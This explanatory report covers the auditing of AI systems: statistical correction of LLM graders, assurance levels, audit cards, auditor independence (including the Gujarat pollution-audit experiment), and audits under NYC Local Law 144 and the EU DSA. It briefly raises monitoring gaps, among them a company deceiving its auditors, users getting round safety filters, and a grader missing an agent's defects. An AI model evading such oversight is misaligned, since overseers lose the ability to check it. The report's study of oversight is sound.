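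People who check 2,100 conversations hardly need the grader. If they drew them at random and found 55 faults, the interval would be about 2.0% to 3.4%, slightly narrower than with the grader. Lee and colleagues likewise find that a grader improves on human judgement alone only for some combinations of accuracy and true rate. The grader would save work mainly if the shop could reuse the same checks in later months. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) allows for reusing checks on a different model in principle, if the grader's error rates stay the same.

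That assumption is hard to verify. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. In a sample of 164 pairs, it correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others, so it was about as accurate as the shop's imagined grader. The researchers then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, including some in which both reviewers were human. The sample had no pairs of that kind, and the researchers call the assumption that the error rates carried over plausible but untested.

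A weak grader makes the correction unstable. If it catches 40% of faults and clears 70% of sound conversations, the correction divides by only 0.10 (0.40 + 0.70 − 1), so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share changes the estimate by ten points. Comparing two corrected estimates is harder still because both are uncertain. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a corrected difference between two experimental conditions with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, so either condition could have scored higher.

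The correction cannot be computed if a grader never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in a batch of 100 test conversations, but the automatic check passed all 100. Its sensitivity was therefore 0 and its specificity 1, which makes the correction's denominator 0. The language model that graded the conversations had written notes about suspected bugs in 125 of a set of 220. However, the check did not use its grades, and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. An auditor who accepted the 0% failure rate would have missed these problems, but reading even 20 conversations would probably have raised doubts.

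### Levels of assurance

Auditors can't be certain of a conclusion, so readers need to know how much work went into it. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor gives either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and states that the agent complied, in all material respects, with the criteria. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the agent did not comply.

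At the refund shop, an auditor giving limited assurance might interview staff, look for unusual changes in the monthly approval rates and check 50 decisions. Reasonable assurance might require checking 1,500 decisions and testing whether the log is complete. ISAE 3000 sets no percentage for either level, and limited assurance can range from barely useful to almost as high as reasonable assurance. The auditor therefore has to describe the work done and warn readers that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. The criteria have to be equally suitable for both levels, so they can't be vaguer for limited assurance.

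Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI models. They define the levels largely by what the auditor still has to accept without verifying.

| Level | Work and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months on one system, mostly through outside access, with a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | $300,000–$600,000 |
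| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, with internal records, samples of logs and interviews across the company | That the sampled areas are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of monitoring, with full access to the models and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
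| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification by several teams, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Very little, though entirely new methods of evasion could still succeed | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but not a gap between the company's documents and what its staff do. At AAL-2, an auditor can find such a gap and selective reporting of favourable results, but may miss long-running concealment.

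In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to become so by the middle of the year, given some investment. They judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They thought both might become possible during 2027 with significant investment, but they were very unsure of these dates and of the costs. They call the levels preliminary sketches. A million-dollar audit would be out of proportion for a shop's vase refunds, but the shop's auditor can still adopt the practice of listing what the audit took on trust.

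### A conclusion about the refund agent

Suppose the auditor checks the new model's June decisions against two of the shop's criteria, the 2% error limit and similar approval rates. The agent handled 10,000 requests that month, but the log for about 2,300 of them, from 8 to 14 June, is missing. The auditor draws 1,500 of the other 7,700 at random. Experienced employees find 15 wrong decisions, a rate of 1.0% with an interval of 0.6% to 1.6%. The approval ratio for late requests from two districts is again 0.75, and its interval still includes the four-fifths threshold.

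Under ISAE 3000, the auditor could reach several kinds of conclusion:

- An unmodified conclusion, in effect a pass, means that the agent met the criteria in all material respects.
- A qualified conclusion means that it met them except for the effects, or possible effects, of a particular problem.
- With a disclaimer, the auditor refuses to conclude because there isn't enough evidence.
- An adverse conclusion means that the agent failed in a way that is both serious and pervasive.

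A problem is pervasive if it extends beyond particular aspects of the subject, affects a substantial part of it, or is fundamental to readers' understanding.

Missing records don't rule out a pass if the auditor can get the evidence another way. The company hosting the chat window may have kept the conversations, in which case employees can judge a sample from the missing week. If it didn't, the auditor can calculate how many errors that week would need to push the month over the limit of 200 in 10,000 requests. At 1.6%, the top of the interval, the rest of June would have contained about 123 errors, so the missing week would need more than 77, an error rate above 3.3%.

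Whether that could have happened depends on why the records are missing. A full disk wouldn't have affected the agent's decisions, but an outage that also cut the agent off from the tracking data might have caused hundreds of errors. If the shop is withholding the log without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor assume the worst, and ISAE 3000 lets the auditor consider withdrawing.

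If nobody can recover the records or explain the gap, a qualified conclusion on the error rate seems right: the agent stayed within its limit in June, except for the possible effects of the missing week. Errors in that week could realistically have put the agent over the limit, so a pass would be too strong. But a disclaimer would mean discarding 1,500 judged decisions that all come from a sound random sample.

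The auditor should refuse to give a conclusion on the approval rates, because the shop receives far too few late requests in a month to narrow the interval enough. A rule about the burden of proof could still determine whether the shop may keep using the agent, but it would not establish the true ratio. The auditor should still publish the estimated ratio and its interval, so that readers can see the rates probably differ. ISAE 3000 allows separate conclusions on separate aspects. A single qualified conclusion on both criteria would be misleading, because the unresolved approval rates are half of what the audit covers.

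Software can sort results in a similar way. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assesses AI tools for finding bugs in code. If required evidence is missing, the result is "inconclusive". A failed mandatory test gives "fail", and a smaller problem gives "pass with exceptions". If the shop's policy required a complete log, the missing week would make the June result inconclusive, however strong the rest of the evidence. Such a rule prevents an auditor from explaining away an awkward gap, but it applies regardless of why the log is missing. Lupo and colleagues measured how quickly their system updates a result (about a millisecond in a single case), but not whether its results were sound.

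### What the report should state

A reader can't judge a conclusion without knowing how the auditor reached it. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard format for this information, based on 25 earlier works and interviews with ten experts. Auditors would justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout. In the June audit, they would explain why they sampled 1,500 decisions, admit that they relied on the shop's employees to judge them fairly, and disclose the missing week. The card also has six headings, which the auditor might fill in like this:

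| Heading | Refund agent, June |
|---|---|
| Who | Two auditors from an outside firm, with their qualifications and experience |
| What | The named model version's decisions against two criteria; the result lapses if the model changes |
| How | Random sampling, the instructions to the employees, and how they settled disagreements |
| Access and resources | The shop's log except for 8 to 14 June; no access to the model's internals; 300 hours of work |
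| Integrity | How the shop chose the auditors and who paid them |
| Review | Who else checked the methods, and where readers can send corrections |

Staufer and colleagues compared this format with 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on advanced AI systems, including some by the developers. They scored each element from 0 (not reported) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. Seventeen of the 20 reports had nothing on integrity, and 13 had nothing on access. The scores measure only how much a report discloses, so an auditor could get full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed the work and justifying that decision. Reporting may have improved since early 2025.

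Audit cards have no heading for the level of assurance. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state that level, explain any exclusions, and recommend how to fix problems. ISAE 3000 requires auditors to keep such recommendations clearly separate from the conclusion, so that readers don't mistake advice for a reservation. It also treats phrases such as "in substantial compliance" as inadequate descriptions of the criteria because they may mislead readers.

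Most shoppers will never open the report and will see at most a badge on the checkout page. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor may use a symbol to convey a conclusion only if the written report is readily available with it, for example through a link. A shopper who followed the link from the refund agent's badge would learn that the auditor had reached no conclusion on whether the agent treats the two districts alike.

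## Who chooses and pays the auditor

The June audit ended with a qualified conclusion on errors and no conclusion on approval rates. If the shop dislikes that result, it can hire a different auditor next year. It chose the auditor, negotiated the scope, pays the fee and largely controls what customers read. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody mentions the next contract.

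The contract can set the auditor's fee regardless of the result. Brundage and colleagues consider this necessary but not sufficient, because the auditor may still expect favourable findings to bring more work. Auditors of the most capable models also depend on the developer for access to its next model. Developers take part voluntarily, usually under confidential contracts that they negotiate case by case. They can influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment, and sometimes outsiders don't learn who the evaluator was.

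A business that chooses which audits to publish can mislead customers even when every auditor is honest. Suppose a borderline agent has a one-in-four chance of passing any given audit. A shop that commissions three independent audits has a 58% chance of getting at least one pass, which it can publish while withholding any failures.

### A field experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from factory audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when a firm no longer chooses or pays its auditor.

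Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports risked losing their certification. Yet plants under this system paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

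The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. The reform ran for two years, 2009 and 2010, and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
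- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were fabricating data to make plants appear narrowly compliant.

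Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured emissions themselves. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The drop was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, which falls to 0.11 when the highest 1% of readings are capped, although the researchers give reasons to think those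 readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and many of them stayed above the limit. Those plants were also the most likely to be punished. The regulator responded with a closure warning or a power cut more than 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when they found it below one and a half times the limit.

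The experiment introduced all four parts together, so it can't establish which of them mattered. Reported pollution jumped just as the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomise them separately. Roughly three in ten plants in each group filed no audit report in a given year, and the reform didn't change that. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They warn that the results might weaken over time, for instance if the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

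### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues believe that all third-party audit markets have this conflict of interest, though they caution that the same reform may not work elsewhere. The most useful result for AI may be that the old safeguards of certification, compulsory rotation and the threat of expulsion did not keep auditors honest while plants chose and paid them.

Spot checks also transfer fairly well to AI audits. A second auditor could recheck 300 of the refund agent's 1,500 sampled decisions. If the first auditor had reported a 1% error rate in the sample when it was really 3%, the second would find about nine errors on average, rather than the three implied by the reported rate.

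However, while two competent laboratories should roughly agree on how much dust comes out of a chimney, two auditors of AI systems may honestly disagree about whether a photograph shows a broken vase, and even more about whether a language model is deceptive. If their pay depended on agreeing with each other, they might stick to conventional tests and miss unfamiliar faults.

Random assignment is easier when auditors are interchangeable. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year and each visit took about a day, but an auditor might need weeks to understand an AI system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they first have to learn a client's books, and the same reasoning would apply to AI audits. The largest difference is that Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity after a bad report, while the refund shop mostly risks losing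 customers, if they hear of the problem.

### Who may audit AI today

For certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an accreditation body assesses the certifier, and the certifier audits the company. The certifiers' general rulebook, which ISO/IEC 42006 supplements for AI, also prohibits them from advising clients on the management systems they certify. A company that wants a certificate from an accredited certifier therefore can't hire just anyone. But it still chooses and pays its certifier, so accreditation doesn't remove the central conflict of interest.

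In the United States, many business buyers ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, for which a licensed accountant examines the supplier's controls over clients' information. The examination follows the standards of the accountants' institute, the AICPA, and is meant to give the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* says that it is not a certification. The AICPA's draft update of the SOC 2 criteria is open for comment until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

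Accountants are also moving into AI. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a joint offering in October. They describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC's certification and retests the agents every quarter, according to *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026).

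The White House accord with AI developers calls for independent assessments but doesn't define independence or set qualifications for assessors. Desai warns that a firm might test controls it helped to design, or accept a scope so narrow that customers mistake a limited finding for a general endorsement. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and stands to gain from stricter rules on who may do this work, but the criticism is reasonable given the gaps in the accord.

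### Allegations of rubber-stamped reports

Some accountants think competition is already lowering the quality of SOC 2 work. In February 2026, *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reported concerns that software vendors' marketing was pressuring audit firms to cut corners. Sean Linton, an audit partner who chairs an AICPA committee on assurance, saw signs that firms might be sacrificing quality and objectivity for speed. His firm competes with the faster providers, and his concern is based on professional impression rather than a measured rate of bad reports.

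A month later, in the anonymous post *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) made the much more serious allegation that the start-up Delve, which sells software for passing compliance audits, fabricated evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for audit firms that rubber-stamped them. The author claimed to have worked for a former client of Delve, according to The American Bazaar. The allegations drew on a leaked spreadsheet of draft reports. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, writes that 493 of 494 reports were allegedly near-identical. Chio is chief executive of Coverbase, which sells tools for assessing suppliers, and has a commercial interest in the failings of SOC 2.

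Delve denied the accusations and called the post misleading. According to Infinity Compliance, Delve said, "We have never signed an audit report," and added that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final reports. In April the start-up accelerator Y Combinator reportedly asked Delve to leave (Captain Compliance, *The Delve Scandal*, a vendor's blog post), though that does not establish fraud. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, had not verified the allegations but considered them specific enough to take seriously.

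Identical test results for different companies, or conclusions written before the tests, would be much harder to explain than similar wording, since reports of this kind follow a standard format. The case concerns reports on security and privacy, not on how well an AI system makes decisions. Unlike the Gujarat findings, the allegations rest on a leak and an anonymous author's reading of it. If they are true, though, the customers who relied on these reports had no easy way to notice the problem.

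### Proposed remedies and their costs

Most of the proposals for AI come from a paper by Brundage and colleagues, which borrows heavily from financial auditing. Several of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, and two work for AIUC, so they have an interest in a larger audit market.

The easiest remedy is to disclose financial ties. Brundage and colleagues want public registers of conflicts of interest and a ban on lead auditors directly owning shares in the company they audit. But disclosure leaves the conflict in place. A shopper who learns that the shop paid its auditor $50,000 can't tell whether the money affected the result. Limiting how much of an auditor's income can come from one client would go further. Other fields treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees, but specialist AI auditors might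 find such a limit hard to meet because so few companies develop the most capable models.

Cooling-off periods would stop people from moving straight from a company to its auditor or the other way, but they would also shrink a very small pool of experts. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations specialising in safety evaluations of the most capable models have only a few hundred full-time staff for this work. They suggest letting a developer's recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions, but acknowledge that the lead auditor might become a front for a subcontractor who does the real work.

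Accreditation could make auditors more competent, and Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with several tiers and specialities such as cybersecurity. In Gujarat, however, the regulator had certified all the auditors who fabricated readings. Detailed requirements might also lock in today's immature methods, and if meeting them is expensive, audit fees will rise. Desai, whose own firm is accredited, concedes that small developers could be priced out.

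Pooled payment deals with the conflict most directly. The money might come from a levy on the industry, a fund run by a regulator, or large customers. Insurers could also pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. However, an insurer would care mainly about the losses it covers, which may not include the $45 a customer wrongly loses on a vase. Someone also has to set the fee. In Gujarat the pool paid nearly twice the old average, and a lower fee might not have covered the measurements. Brundage and colleagues find too little evidence to recommend a particular payment model, but want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

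They also propose a public-interest body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, which the US created after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The body would set standards, have a separate auditor repeat some audits, and revoke the accreditation of bad auditors. The repeated audits would resemble Gujarat's spot checks. The body would also fill a gap that Oliver identifies in SOC 2, where it is unclear who oversees the auditors when only private companies rely on their reports.

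Such a body would need new laws to have real power, and it would compete for the same scarce experts. AI can also change in months, while traditional standards take years to revise. The industry might come to dominate the body, so Brundage and colleagues want many of its board members to come from outside both AI and auditing. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

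Auditors also need protection from the companies they criticise. A developer might sue over an honest report that lowered its share price, and audit firms are usually much smaller than developers. Brundage and colleagues favour a legal safe harbour for auditors who follow good practice, but want it narrow enough that the developer, the auditor or both remain liable for any harm.

### Internal auditors and embedded outsiders

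All these remedies make outside auditors more independent, but none gives them the knowledge internal auditors already have. The shop's own staff know that the courier scans parcels late in one district, can ask the engineer who wrote the agent's instructions, and can start work the day a new model arrives. An outsider has to learn such details first, and the shop pays for the time.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies as a compromise. They would have about as much access as Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, put the idea to Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argued that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents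 are as useless to them as none. But he also expected embedded auditors to make friends with the staff and find it harder to criticise them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Under the proposal, Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thought that reserving any right to redact defeated the purpose, and Edwards expected redactions to be political and commercial decisions. Some redaction seems unavoidable if auditors see model weights or unpatched security flaws, but the company need not make the final decision. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes over redactions to arbitration.

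The shop could divide the work similarly. Its staff would judge a sample of decisions every month, since they know the policy and the couriers. An outsider whom the shop neither chose nor paid directly would then judge a random fifth of those cases again, without warning, and publish how often they disagreed with the staff.

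## Whether required audits are done and faults are fixed

An independent auditor helps customers only if the audit takes place and the company fixes the faults the auditor finds. New York City's law on hiring tools and the EU's Digital Services Act both require yearly audits and have been in force long enough to have a track record.

### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers in New York City from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. For each sex and racial group, the auditor reports an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group.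 The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require employers to fix a tool with a low ratio, although other discrimination laws still apply. Its drafters relied on publicity instead, reasoning that applicants could avoid biased employers and that employers would want good figures to show.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

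The 95% of these employers with no published audit did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, for example if the employer gives its score more weight than any other criterion. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer with no published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those believed the law did not apply to them.

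Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad result. The fine for one continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would help the plaintiff. In the reports that Wright and colleagues found, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. Nearly all the tools in those reports may have been fair, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, if not most, fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

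*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports less favorable results from a longer search. The search found 44 reports containing 116 audits published by early November 2024, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios, so most ratios can still be above that threshold. Of the 25 reports from 2023, only 13 were followed by another in 2024. Some of the other 12 employers may have dropped their tools, which would end the audit requirement.

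Even where both years' reports exist, they don't show whether anyone fixed the faults. They often omit the tool's version number, so a better ratio could come from a fix, a new product or a different set of applicants. Some employers reused data from the period covered by the previous year's report. Others posted the new report at the old web address, so only people who had saved the earlier one could still read it.

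Some of the audits could hardly have found bias. About 16% of the reports relied on test data instead of real applicants, and at least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Also, 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, which can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 women and half of the men, so the women's selection rate is 0.8 times the men's. Another 50 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 50 were women, the ratio would be 0.53 if the tool rejected them all (40 of 150 women selected) and 1.2 if it selected them all (90 of 150).

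Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. In 70% of cases, the true ratio could have been below 0.8. They concede that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, 28% of the ratios could still have been below 0.8.

### How the city enforced its law

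In December 2025, New York State's comptroller published a review of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Several may belong to one company, so fewer than half of the 32 may have been at fault.

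The department relied mostly on complaints and received few. When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer instead. Better call routing would solve only part of the problem, since many rejected applicants never learn that software played a part in the decision. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) also told the city council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law.

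The city accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised stricter reviews and more help from its technology office. But it declined to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had already found, or to set up a way of finding violations that nobody complains about. It saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt, who consider the enforcement inadequate, write for DCI Consulting, a firm that sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. But the contrast between one problem and 17 comes from the comptroller, who has no such interest.

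### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms in the EU. Its Article 37 requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to hire an independent auditor at least once a year (DSA Observatory, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, 2025). The auditors examine the algorithms that recommend videos, target advertisements and help to moderate posts, but much of what they examine isn't AI, such as the wording of terms and conditions.

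Unlike Local Law 144, the DSA requires platforms to respond to bad audit results. For each obligation, the auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is not fully positive, the auditor also gives recommendations and, where applicable, a timeframe, as Google notes in the report on its second audit. The platform then has a month to say what it will do or justify doing nothing.

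All 19 platforms in the first round published audit reports in late 2024, and all 25 due in the second round except Temu and XNXX had done so by December 2025, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). One likely reason compliance was higher than in New York is that the European Commission designates each platform by name, so none can decide for itself that the law doesn't apply.

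| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative opinion overall | 16 | 19 |
| Obligations with a positive opinion | 72% | 79% |
| Obligations with a positive opinion and comments | 17% | 15% |
| Obligations with a negative opinion | 11% | 6% |

A few failed obligations are enough to make the overall opinion negative, so the lower rows are more informative. They suggest that platforms fixed some faults. Negative opinions on recommender systems disappeared in the second round, and transparency reports improved significantly. Some auditors used a separate category for faults that the platform had fixed during the audit period.

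Other areas got worse. Platforms must promptly tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. In the second round, 43% of reports had a negative opinion on compliance with this duty, and KPMG saw little evidence of lasting fixes. Wikipedia, the only platform with no negative opinions in the first round, had the highest share of them in the second.

KPMG, which sells DSA audits, describes the overall trend as steady improvement. The percentages are a rough guide at best. They exclude obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion, so a fault drops out of the count if the next auditor declines to judge it. The second round also includes four platforms that the first did not.

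### How X's negative findings disappeared

X, formerly Twitter, shows how this can happen. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or public health. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one of the 19 platforms' auditors to give negative opinions on these duties. It found that X had not properly analysed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, arguing that the Commission was still investigating it and might reach a different view, and that X replaced FTI with BDO for the second round.

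BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, to withhold an opinion on any obligation the Commission is investigating, and BDO followed that advice. X therefore has no negative opinion on any single obligation in KPMG's second-round figures, although BDO's overall opinion was negative because of the number of open investigations. None of this shows that X corrected the faults FTI described.

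Auditors say they withhold opinions because the Commission may hold evidence they haven't seen. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all received disclaimers on systemic risk for this reason in the first round. Albert suspects that the auditors also fear being contradicted and held liable. As a result, readers learn least about the platforms that worry the regulator most. X's switch to a more cautious auditor is hard to separate from the wider problem that companies pick their own auditors, but 17 of the original 19 platforms kept theirs.

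Where auditors did give opinions on systemic risk, they mostly checked procedures. Platforms must assess the risks of a major new feature before releasing it. The auditors of Google Search, Booking.com and AliExpress recommended clearer internal rules on when an assessment is needed, which a platform can fully adopt by rewriting a policy. They did not judge whether any feature already released should have been assessed.

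Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, reached a similar judgement about more technical duties. They compared the first-round audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on recommender systems, protection of minors, and advertising based on sensitive data, and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. They propose that auditors create simulated users and record what the platform shows them. Earlier research they cite found that TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain test accounts with "You commented on similar videos", though those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who only confirmed that TikTok displays explanations would have passed TikTok despite these false ones.

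The clearest consequences so far came from the Commission. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for poor advertising transparency and a misleading verification badge, and secured binding commitments from TikTok on advertising, according to *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in KPMG's journal Compact. By then the Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information, which led to 15 investigations, three of which had concluded. The audits may have helped with these cases, but the public record doesn't show how much.

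### Responses to findings about the most capable models

Developers of the most capable AI models have mostly had no legal duty to respond to outside evaluators. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public signs that they respond anyway. The researchers collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings. They classed 211 of these as adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a credible safety hazard by the developers' own published standards. Of the 211, 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

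For 154 of the 179 (86.0%), they found no specific and proportionate response from the company. A response counted only if the company took a particular measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, documented it publicly and attributed it explicitly. Governments responded even less firmly. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

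The share of faults left unrepaired could be much lower than 86%, because the study can miss repairs. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model helps users write malware, and the developer adds a filter two weeks later under the heading "improved safeguards". If the developer doesn't mention the evaluator, the study counts the finding as having no response. The study also can't detect repairs that a company never announces, and companies have some reason not to announce them, since a detailed description can help attackers.

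A documented response doesn't prove that the repair worked either. A new filter counts as a documented response even if users get round it the following week. The study covers third-party evaluations in general, many of which wouldn't count as audits. An evaluator may publish a worrying result without agreeing criteria with the developer, or without expecting a reply.

A missing record, though, matters almost as much to customers as a missing repair, because they can't tell the two apart from outside. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluation with oversight in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend borrowing those fields' formal arrangements for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. In the refund example, the shop would have to respond to a finding of 14 wrongful refusals by a fixed date, and the auditor would test the repaired agent on those 14 cases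 and similar new ones.

### Whether publicity brings repair

The best-known evidence that audits can lead companies to fix faults comes from face analysis. Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study of gender classification named three companies, Microsoft, IBM and Face++. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested those companies' products in August 2018, about 15 months after the original tests, using the same photographs of members of parliament. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named.

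| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Amazon and Kairos, which had not faced the same publicity, still made about as many errors as the named companies had a year earlier.

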